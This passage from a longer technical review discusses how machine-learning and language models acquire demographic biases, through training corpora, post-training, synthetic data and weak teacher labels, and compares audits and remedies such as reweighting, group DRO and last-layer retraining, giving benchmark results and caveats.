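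2. They measured how likely each model found sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", averaged over ten wordings, and ranked the groups for each disease.
3. They compared the models' rankings with the rankings from the corpus and, for the 15 diseases with suitable official figures, with real American disease rates.

They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of groups on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Six groups make 15 pairs, so rankings that agree on 12 pairs and disagree on three have a τ of (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

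Chen and colleagues report that the models' preferences followed the corpus, regardless of their size or design, and differed substantially from the real rates. They also tested models with other training data, including versions of Llama and Mistral, in four languages. Different forms of post-training did little to make a model's answers consistent across languages.

The agreement with the corpus may partly reflect word frequency. If a corpus mentions one group far more often than the others, that group can rank first by count for almost every disease. A model that had learned only how common each word is would tend to produce the same ranking. The counts also include irrelevant uses, such as "white blood cells", because software for filtering them out was too slow for a corpus of this size.

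The disagreement with real rates is harder to interpret, because the sentences and the official figures measure different things. For example, a town might have 700 White and 100 Black residents, with a disease affecting 8% of the White residents and 12% of the Black residents. It would then have 56 White patients and 12 Black patients. A model that ranked "patients are usually White" highest would match these patient counts, but its ranking would conflict with the disease rates.

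*Cross-Care* makes it plausible that models absorb associations from their corpus, but it does not prove that a particular association caused a particular answer. The evidence is more indirect for models with undisclosed training data. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compares associations between diseases and groups in public datasets with GPT-4's outputs, but those datasets are only a stand-in for GPT-4's training data.

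A stronger test is to retrain the model on a different corpus. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on HC4, a collection of 89 billion tokens of healthcare text, with models trained on two general web corpora. The HC4 models prescribed opioid painkillers too readily for Native American and for Middle Eastern or North African patients, and too rarely for elderly ones. Models trained on the web corpora had different patterns of error, so the choice of corpus does matter. But the corpora differ in many ways, and the patterns also varied with the design of the model, so the result does not identify the correlations responsible.

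### Audits that change one feature

Most researchers examine only the model's answers. They apply the swap test, comparing two prompts that differ in a single clue to a person's identity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, call collections of such prompts counterfactual datasets. One example pairs "I am a Black woman and I love this song" with the same sentence about a White man. A program that scores the mood of a text should score both the same.

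The clue can also be a way of speaking. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models evaluate job candidates' answers. Every model was biased against answers with hedging phrases, but only about half scored answers with accent markers significantly differently from answers without them. The paper describes the accent bias as strongest in larger models, citing a *p*-value of about 10<sup>−15</sup> for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. But a *p*-value does not measure the size of a bias, and a small model with the same average bias could have no significant result if its scores varied more.

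In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models linked African American English with negative traits and less prestigious jobs, even when the prompt did not mention race. Post-training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable without removing this prejudice. The study compared African American English with Standard American English. The two differ in both their speakers' race and their social prestige, so either could explain the result.

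Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji designed a newer experiment to separate the effect of race from that of prestige, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the two American varieties and wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in all four. Ten models with public weights then rated the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, giving more than half a million scores for words such as "reliable" and "shady". If the models scored writers of Pidgin and African American English lower, but not writers of Nigerian Standard English, prestige would be a better explanation than race.

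The researchers found that models can associate the varieties with different stereotypes. Orji argues that only dialect can explain such differences, since the meaning stays the same. That is true if "dialect" covers everything about the wording, but Pidgin spellings are rare in most English text, and a model might react badly to any unfamiliar spelling. A fifth version, with odd spellings that have no link to a social group, would help distinguish prejudice from a reaction to unfamiliar spelling.

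Models that take speech as input can react to an accent directly. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used voice cloning to produce questions in six accents. The effects were mostly small. The largest gap in helpfulness was 0.59 points, between LFM2-Audio's answers to Southern British and Eastern European speakers. For another model, Qwen3-Omni, the gap was 0.14. The models were about equally respectful to everyone, so any harm lay in the quality of their advice.

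The same researchers also had a language model pick the best and worst answers in 238 groups. It chose the answer to the Eastern European speaker as the worst 52 times and the answer to the Chinese speaker 45 times, compared with about 40 each expected by chance. No accent differed significantly from mainstream American English in the full analysis.

*VIBE* (2026) found more consistent differences with recordings of real people. The models' ranking by accent bias was similar on a second set of recordings, which had different accents and sentences (correlation 0.76). The average disparity score was highest when the models gave advice (8.25) and lowest when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). The second set had only 24 speakers, so individual voices could account for some of an apparent accent effect. Voice cloning reduces that problem, but a cloned accent may not sound like a real one.

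### Why the audits rarely identify the data

An audit of this kind can show that a model uses a feature, but not how the model came to use it. Suppose a model prefers the younger of two applicants with the same skills. Three different causes could produce this answer. The model's corpus might contain many sentences that link older workers with outdated methods. The people who wrote its post-training examples might have favoured recent graduates. Or the model might infer from an early graduation date that the degree is out of date, rather than rely on a correlation with age learned from hiring decisions.

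An audit can also change more than intended, because a first name indicates social class as well as race and sex, and a dialect indicates where someone lives. A researcher with access to the training corpus could check whether a suspected correlation exists, but a corpus of this size contains so many correlations that some will match almost any bias. Testing whether the suspected text caused the answer would require pretraining the model again without that text, which is very expensive for a large model.

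Comparing a model before and after post-training is much easier, because some developers publish both versions. Both have the same design and pretraining, so a difference in bias must come from post-training or from its effect on how the model handles the prompt.

### Age bias before and after post-training

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) made this comparison for ten models from ten developers. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose one to interview. The researchers generated 760 such pairs, covering 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. They then made eight versions of each pair by changing one applicant's name, which was typically Black or White and male or female, and graduation year, which implied an age below 35 or above 45. Each model judged every version 20 times, ten with the altered applicant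 first and ten with the altered applicant second.

Their measure of bias is the change in how often the model chose the altered applicant, after allowing for how well both applicants' job titles, degrees and skills matched the vacancy. These are the results for all ten models together, in percentage points:

| Characteristic | Base models | Change after post-training | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
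| Black rather than White | −0.3 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Female rather than male | +2.0 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Older rather than younger | −2.1 | −3.6 | −5.7 |

The changes for race and sex depended heavily on a few models. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the change for race almost disappeared. The change for age was more widespread, with eight of the ten models becoming less favourable to older applicants. It went in the same direction when the models rated one applicant at a time on a ten-point scale, but averaged only 0.075 points.

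The table supports the conclusion that post-training nearly tripled an existing age bias, which is weaker than Bone and colleagues' claim that the bias is new. Several base models also had little chance to show a bias, because they barely took the applications into account. The skill weight in the next table measures how strongly a model's choice depended on the match between the applicant's skills and the vacancy.

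| Model | Skill weight: base | Skill weight: post-trained | Age effect: base | Age effect: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.23 | 2.96 | −3 points | −1 point |
| GLM 4 | 2.22 | 3.01 | −6 | −13 |
| Falcon H1 | 1.92 | 3.13 | −4 | −2 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0 | −2 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.30 | 2.37 | −5 | −9 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.59 | 2.55 | −2 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.30 | 3.29 | −1 | −2 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 0 | −5 |
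| Moonlight | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0 | −5 |
| Granite 4 | 0.03 | 2.83 | 0 | −10 |

Neither skills nor age had much effect on the choices of the base version of Granite 4. As with the weak models in the prompt experiments, the small age effect is not good evidence of fairness. The age effect worsened by only one to two points on average in the four families whose base models already gave the most weight to skills, and by about five in the other six. Post-training may therefore have increased the age bias partly by teaching models to use the information in an application, which would allow an association from pretraining to affect the choice. GLM 4 does not fit this explanation well, because its base model used skills heavily and its age effect still worsened by seven points.

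Olmo's developer also publishes intermediate versions, which show that most of the change in age bias came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The age effect went from −5.1 points in the base model to −10.1 after this stage. It was −9.3 after the two later stages, which train a model on preferences between answers and on tasks with checkable solutions. The skill weight also rose most during supervised fine-tuning, from 1.30 to 1.94, but it kept rising to 2.37 in the later stages while the age bias shrank slightly. A model can evidently make better use of skills without becoming more age-biased.

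This narrows the search from all of a model's training to one dataset, at least for one model, but it does not show that the dataset contains a correlation between age and hiring. A researcher could look for examples in the fine-tuning data that link the two, remove them and repeat fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than repeating pretraining. Bone and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Itay Itzhak and colleagues, which found that language models' cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and less from fine-tuning. The result for age may therefore not extend to other biases.

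The post-trained models also agreed with one another more than the base models did. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant in the pair more than half the time. The share of applicants excluded in this way rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones. Most of the increase came from agreement about which applicant was better qualified. If all ten models always agreed, about half of all applicants would count as excluded, because one applicant in each pair always loses.

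Age accounted for most of the difference between groups. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, the gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, although their ratio fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Unlike the pymetrics records, these figures cover ten judgements about one vacancy with the same rival, so they do not show how often a person would fail across many different applications.

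### Training on text that models have written

A model's bias can also enter the training data of later models, because a growing share of web text comes from language models. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and 27,752 short professional biographies. The biographies covered 28 professions in equal numbers, but many professions had far more men than women or the reverse.

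The researchers first trained the model on the real biographies. The model then wrote new ones, which became the training data for the next round. They repeated this for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, the model was given the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of the text was synthetic. In the "few-shot" version, it was given three real biographies from a profession and wrote a complete new one.

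After each round, the model read real biographies it had not seen before and chose between each person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gap score summarises how differently the model recognised men and women in the same profession. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Round | Gap score: seeded | MMLU: seeded | Gap score: few-shot | MMLU: few-shot |
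|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

In the seeded version, the model became better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones. Existing associations grew stronger, much as they did in the photographs of cooking, except that each round started from the exaggerated output of the last. The few-shot gap rose and then fell almost to its starting value. By then the model scored at about chance level on MMLU, and its accuracy at choosing professions had dropped from 80.1% to 71.7%, so the smaller gap does not indicate recovery.

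Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general performance does. The first round fits this, since the gap grew while MMLU hardly changed in the seeded version. After that, fairness and general performance declined together. The researchers also cite perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It fell from 16.1 to 10.6 over the five seeded rounds. But they calculated it on each round's own training text, and a model predicts text it wrote more easily, so the drop is poor evidence that the model still performed well.

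In a second experiment, every round started from the same model, so only the text carried over between rounds. The gap score still rose, to between 14.2 and 19.7, while MMLU never fell below 37%. Across both experiments, the gap was above its starting value in all 20 rounds. The synthetic text therefore probably had an effect, though all 20 comparisons use the same starting model, and swings of three or four points between rounds suggest considerable noise. The other measures were less consistent. One score for gender stereotypes doubled over the seeded rounds, from 0.51 to 1.02, but on another test the share of stereotyped sentences that the model preferred fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

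### Labels from a weaker model

A model can also inherit a bias through the labels it trains on. In weak-to-strong training, a small "teacher" model learns a task from a limited set of correct labels, then labels a much larger dataset. A stronger "student" model trains on the teacher's labels and often becomes more accurate than the teacher. Researchers study this method because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

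Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked what happens when a group is scarce in either dataset. Let *m<sub>T</sub>* be the minority's share of the teacher's data and *m<sub>S</sub>* its share of the student's. In the simplest case of their theory, the student has plenty of data and encodes group membership through different features from the teacher's. On a test set with equal groups, the errors that better training could have avoided are then proportional to

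$$\text{teacher: } k + D\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - m_T\right)^2 \qquad \text{student: } 1 + D\,(m_S - m_T)^2$$

Here *D* is larger when the teacher's features separate the groups more clearly, and *k*, which is at least 2, is larger when the teacher uses more features to encode the group. With *k* = 3 and *D* = 50, the errors are:

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
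|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 3.0 | 11.1 |
| 5% | 5% | 13.1 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 13.1 | 11.1 |

The student does best when both datasets have the same mix of groups, even if that mix is badly skewed. The teacher's predictions are most reliable, on average, for the mix it trained on. A student with the same mix can average out many of the teacher's mistakes, but one with a different mix learns some of them as if they were part of the task. In the second row, a skewed dataset makes the student much worse than its teacher, and adding more examples with the same skew would not help.

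Liu and colleagues checked the pattern on four image datasets, including Waterbirds and a set of faces in which age and sex are correlated. They paired five pretrained image networks as teachers and students and trained only the last layer of each, so the results may not carry over to language models trained by updating all their weights. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, the student improved as its own data became more balanced. When the teacher was trained on the original skewed data, a student whose data had the same skew beat the teacher on every dataset, but its advantage shrank as the minority's share of its data rose towards one half. The teacher stayed the same, so the student was getting worse, including on the worst cell in the cases where the researchers could measure it. A developer who adds minority examples but lets a skewed model label them can therefore harm the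 people the examples were meant to help.

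## Trials of remedies

A skew in the training data is a cause of a disparity if removing the skew, and changing nothing else, shrinks the disparity. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran this test on Waterbirds by varying how often the background matched the type of bird in the training images. After standard training, worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the two matched in 50% of the images, 73.8% at 95% and 38.4% at 100%, so the skew caused most of the failure.

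Other trials are harder to interpret. A disparity that remains after balancing may come from something that was not balanced, such as wrong labels. A remedy that works without changing the data proves little about the cause, because a remedy can reduce a disparity without removing what caused it.

### Three ways to train on skewed data

Developers can rarely collect balanced data, so most remedies are meant to get the same effect from skewed data. The three best-known ones require each training example to be labelled with its cell. Let *L<sub>g</sub>* be the model's average loss on cell *g*, *n<sub>g</sub>* the number of examples in it, *n* the total number of examples and *m* the number of cells.

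| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Standard training | $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g$ |
| Reweighting | $\sum_g \frac{1}{m} L_g$ |
| Subsampling | The same sum as reweighting, but on a smaller dataset |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | $\max_g L_g$ |

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by *n*/(*m n<sub>g</sub>*), so that every cell has the same total weight. In the hiring archive, a hired woman gets a weight of 6.25, a rejected man 1.04, and a hired man or a rejected woman 0.69, so each cell counts as 250 records.

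Subsampling randomly discards examples until every cell is the size of the smallest, and training then proceeds in the standard way. The archive would shrink from 1,000 records to 160, with 40 in each cell. Half of the remaining records would be exceptions to the shortcut, so a large model could no longer rely on the shortcut and memorise a few exceptions.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on whichever cell is currently worst. Sagawa and colleagues designed a version that works on small batches of data:

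1. Give every cell the same weight, *q<sub>g</sub>*.
2. Draw an example from a cell and calculate the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply that cell's weight by e<sup>η × loss</sup>, where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the cell's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 on hired women and 0.2 on the other three cells, and η is 0.1. After each cell has had one turn, the weight on hired women rises from 25% to 28.5%. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 67% after ten turns each. As the model improves on hired women, their weight stops growing and another cell may come to have the largest weight. Reweighting instead sets the weights in advance from the size of each cell, so a small cell gets a large weight even if it is easy to learn.

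### Results with known groups

Group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA at the usual settings. Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% both with it and with standard training. Both networks had fitted nearly every training image, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little left to improve. The method began to work when a stronger penalty on squared weights, or a shorter training run, kept the networks from fitting nearly every training image.

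| Benchmark and settings | Worst-group accuracy: standard | Worst-group accuracy: group DRO | Average accuracy: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, default | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds, default | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| MultiNLI, short training | 66.0% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as performing similarly to standard training at default settings, but on Waterbirds it was 17 points better. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men rose to 86.7%, so the 1,387 training photographs of them contained enough information to classify most new ones correctly. A shortage of examples therefore cannot explain most of the original failure.

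Simpler methods performed nearly as well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their version of CivilComments has only four groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the eight identities.

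| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting by label only | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweighting by cell | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling by cell | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Many of the other differences between the balancing methods are no larger than the variation between runs. Subsampling was about seven times faster than group DRO because it uses so little data, keeping 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA.

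The subsampling result is useful evidence about cause. The smallest Waterbirds cell has 56 training images before and after subsampling, and the network sees fewer images of every other kind. Its accuracy on the worst cell still rose from 85.5% to 89.1%, so the surplus of majority images must have been doing some harm. (The networks had already learned from other photographs. One trained from scratch on 224 images would probably have done badly.)

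The first row of the table may be the most surprising. Standard training reached 79.7% on CelebA, almost twice the 41.1% it reached in 2019. Idrissi and colleagues had chosen its settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy, which requires validation data labelled by group. When they used average accuracy instead, the methods lost between 10 and 24 points on average across the four benchmarks. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

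### Retraining the last layer

A network may fail on a minority group because it never learned the core feature, or because it learned the feature but gives it too little influence. To distinguish these explanations, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on skewed Waterbirds images and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for the network trained with a 95% correlation, and from 38.4% to 94% for the one trained with a 100% correlation. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The skewed networks could recognise the birds almost as well, but the background had too much influence on their predictions.

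That finding suggests a cheap repair, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the skewed data.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal features into a decision.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small, held-out set in which all cells are the same size.

If the network has memorised its training examples, retraining on them gives worse results than retraining on held-out data, because the network's internal features for those examples make the shortcut look more reliable than it is.

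The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on other photographs, so their ability to recognise birds may not have come from the skewed data. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images, much like those in the simplicity-bias experiments. The simple upper image was the spurious feature and the harder lower image was the core feature. When the upper image matched the label in 95% or 99% of cases, a new last layer could extract the core feature from the network almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. With a perfect correlation, this still worked for two of the three kinds of pair, even though the original networks had scored 0% in the worst cell, but it did not work well for the hardest pair, a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Simplicity bias can therefore prevent a network from learning the core feature well,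 but in less extreme cases it mainly affects how much the network uses that feature.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

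A still lighter repair leaves the whole network alone and rescales its predictions. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, choose the label *y* with the largest value of

$$\frac{g_y}{\pi_y} \times P(y \mid x)$$

where π<sub>y</sub> is the label's share of the training data and *g<sub>y</sub>* is a weight that the method finds using held-out data. With two labels, this amounts to moving the cut-off. If a hiring model is too reluctant to accept anyone, a lower cut-off helps, but it cannot change the order in which the model ranks two applicants. A woman whom the model ranks too low because of her sex stays below the same men.

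### When nobody has recorded the groups

Many datasets don't record sex or race, and a developer may not know which feature is the problem. *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes using a model's early mistakes as a substitute for group labels:

1. Train a model in the standard way for a short time.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on the same data, with each listed example repeated λ times.

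The method relies on networks learning the shortcut first. A model that used only the background in Waterbirds would misclassify exactly the 240 training birds on an unusual background. With λ = 20, those birds would count about as much as the other 4,555 together. But if the early mistakes are mostly on blurred or mislabelled pictures, the second model's training will emphasize those.

Just Train Twice doesn't use group labels in training, but its developers used validation data with group labels to choose its settings. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested the method without those labels in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. On CelebA, the method's worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with labelled validation data and 48.3% without, below the 57.6% they got from standard training. The 81.1% comes from earlier work and the 48.3% from their own runs, so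 differences in implementation may explain part of the drop. In records of patients with acute heart disease, the method scored 67.2% without group labels, compared with 93.3% for standard training.

Gourabathina and colleagues compared their own method, MARLA, with 24 others, though not every method appears in every test. These are some of the worst-group accuracies when no group labels were available for training or validation:

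| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 41.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 60.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 75.8% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% | 71.6% | 75.3% |

MARLA starts with a network trained in the standard way and a held-out fifth of the training data. It gives more weight to held-out examples whose correct label the network assigns a low probability, and finds the few directions in the network's internal features along which these examples vary most. It then learns a correction to the output that can use only those directions. When the researchers removed this restriction and retrained the whole last layer with the same example weights, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from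 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert.

The developers of a method usually tune it more carefully than its rivals, so independent researchers should check MARLA's lead. A rival that combines several classifiers came within two points of MARLA on the four benchmarks where both have results. When complete group labels were available for choosing settings, other methods did better than MARLA on some benchmarks. Two of these methods reached about 89% on CelebA, compared with MARLA's 85.0%. The comparison supports correcting a trained network on held-out data when group labels are missing, but it does not identify one best method.

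When only some groups are known, group DRO may also sacrifice a group missing from its list, because it minimises the worst loss among the listed groups only. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that this risk, or a lack of benefit, follows from omitting at least one group. Either standard training would have done just as well for the listed groups, or some optimal group DRO model serves the omitted group worse than standard training does. This need not be true of every omitted group. In their tests with one known attribute, group DRO still beat standard training for the worst group overall, by about 28 points on CheXpert and 15 to 19 on CivilComments.

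With very little data, the usual methods struggle even when the groups are known. Delzer and Bender found that methods using explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which slightly alters images to reverse the model's decision and adds the altered images to the training data. This contradicts the benchmark results less than it seems to, because Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it throughout training. The minority groups in Delzer and Bender's validation data were also too small for choosing settings reliably.

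### Limits of balancing

Balancing one attribute leaves other correlations in place. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four two-word reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will misread "not very good".

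A developer could also balance the pairs, making each equally common with both labels. But then nothing in the data would distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. More generally, if the longest text has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* words removes everything a model could learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations but keeps enough of the useful ones.

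They also argue that full balancing would be undesirable, because people rely on default assumptions when a sentence leaves something out. Someone who asks who the president is, without giving a year, usually means the current one. A model trained on data that balanced such facts away would have no default to use.

This argument is strong against trying to remove every correlation, but weaker against balancing a chosen attribute. Making sex independent of the outcome in the hiring archive would leave the work-sample test as informative as before within each sex. A fairness remedy should also remove some defaults, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations and help models generalise.

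Even balancing one attribute can fail, depending on how the correlation arose. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) analyses this with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Its main result is that balancing the data is not the same as deleting an arrow from the graph.

Reweighting training data can leave a double standard in place. Suppose men's and women's test scores are both spread evenly from 0 to 100, and managers hired men who scored above 60 but women only above 80. A developer weights the four combinations of sex and hiring outcome so that hires make up half of each sex's total weight, and sex alone no longer predicts the outcome. At a score of 70, however, every man was still hired and every woman was still rejected. No choice of weights for the four groups can change that, so a model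 that sees both sex and score will learn the double standard.

Balancing has also created a correlation between sex and test score. The average score was 50 for both sexes in the original records, but in the reweighted ones it is 55 for men and 65 for women, because the few women who were hired had very high scores and now count for more. If the developer then adds a penalty that forces the model to represent men and women alike, the penalty may remove information about test scores. *Mind the Graph* likewise warns that balancing and such penalties may work badly together, and it advises against balancing by default.

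A remedy can also stop working when the setting changes, as happened with the chest X-ray networks at new hospitals.

### Prompting compared with conventional methods

Developers can try to reduce bias in a language model's decisions by changing its prompt, for example with balanced demonstrations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight prompting methods with eight conventional ones. They used three sets of records, covering income, reoffending and credit-card default, each with two sensitive attributes. The conventional methods altered the training data, the training or the predictions of small models such as logistic regression. The prompting methods gave GPT-4o-mini 16 demonstrations chosen or relabelled in different ways. Averaged over the six tasks, their results work out as follows:

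| | Demographic parity difference: no remedy | With remedies | Accuracy: no remedy | With remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional models | 0.154 | 0.076 | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.237 | 0.148 | 73.0% | 68.7% |

The conventional methods ended with higher accuracy than prompting and about half the disparity. Part of that advantage existed before any remedy, because the untreated language model was already more biased and less accurate. The conventional remedies then cut the disparity by about 50% and the prompting methods by about 38%. Much of the difference also comes from one task, predicting reoffending with race as the attribute. Without that task, the final disparity of the conventional methods is 31% lower than that of prompting, rather than 48% lower. Li and colleagues also tested four stronger language models, including GPT-5, on the income data, and the overall result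 did not change.

Li and colleagues argue that earlier researchers found better results for prompting because they used test sets with equal numbers in every cell. When Li's team switched from such a set to a random sample of the income data, the average demographic parity difference more than doubled. That increase overstates how much the balanced set favoured prompting, because the measure depends on the test set's base-rate gap, as in the earlier income experiments. The gap in true positive rates is a better guide. It barely changed for sex (0.093 on the balanced set and 0.089 on the random one), but for race it rose from 0.090 to 0.172. Some of that rise may be noise, because a random sample of 512 people includes few high earners from the smaller racial group.

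Training the language models on all the records worked better than showing them 16 in a prompt. When Li and colleagues first applied a conventional correction to the data, training cut the demographic parity difference by 42% compared with prompting. The trained models were still not significantly fairer than conventional models in any of 18 comparisons. Fairness is therefore little reason to replace a conventional model with a language model for decisions based on tables of records.

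### Fairness instructions and internal edits

Conventional models cannot give salary advice in conversation, and the simplest remedy for a chatbot is to ask it to be fair. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested this on nine models with questions from imaginary Indian computer-science graduates about what salary to expect. Each question stated one fact about the graduate's caste, religion, region, gender, disability or home town, and the researchers compared answers to questions that differed only in that fact. If the two salaries are *S<sub>a</sub>* and *S<sub>b</sub>*, the gap between them is

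$$\frac{|S_a - S_b|}{(S_a + S_b)/2} \times 100$$

They then added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." In English, the average gap shrank for seven of the nine models. It shrank most for Sarvam 105B, from 46.8% to 34.9%, but grew slightly for DeepSeek V3.2 and clearly for GLM 5.1. In Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, the gap grew only for GLM 5.1.

The measure also counts erratic answers, so a smaller gap does not always mean less discrimination. Across the whole study, Sarvam 105B's rankings of the groups were almost unrelated when the wording of a question changed. The instruction may have made its answers steadier without changing how it treats any particular group. The researchers don't know why the instruction backfired in GLM 5.1, and a developer would have to test each model separately. Similarly, appeals to fairness in the hiring game with invented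 groups reduced the sorting only in some cases.

Another option is to change the model's internal state while it is working. A common method first finds a direction *v*, of length 1, along which the model's internal numbers *h* differ most clearly between, say, male and female applicants. It then replaces *h* with

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h - c)\,v$$

where *c* is a neutral value, such as the midpoint between the two groups. Every applicant now has the same value *c* along that direction, and the rest of the internal state is unchanged.

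Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a large gap between how well bias remedies work in existing tests and in realistic settings. They recommend that developers consider internal edits and not rely on prompts alone. An internal edit does not depend on the model following an instruction, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have. It may also miss information about sex that lies along directions the edit doesn't target, or remove something useful, as erasing age from a medical model can remove signs of disease. If an edit reduces a disparity, that is evidence that the model was using the information, but it does not show which training data taught the model to use it.

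### Lower accuracy and levelling down

Most remedies lower average accuracy. In the best results of Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO lowered it by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI, while raising worst-group accuracy by 28, 41 and 11 points. A model that uses the shortcut scores well on these averages because it is right about the majority, so a remedy that lowers them can still raise accuracy where the correlation does not hold. In the earlier example of two yes-or-no features, the shortcut's accuracy would fall from 95% to 50% if the spurious feature no longer predicted the label, while the core feature's would stay at 85%.

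A remedy can also favour small cells too much. Small cells tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding *C*/√*n<sub>g</sub>* to each cell's loss in group DRO. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest Waterbirds cell, which has 56 images, but only 0.03 to that of the largest, which has 3,498. Tuning *C* raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. But with *C* = 4, the small cells did better at the expense of the large ones. Reweighting similarly overemphasised the smallest cell on MultiNLI and left worst-group accuracy at 64.8%, below the 66.4% of standard training.

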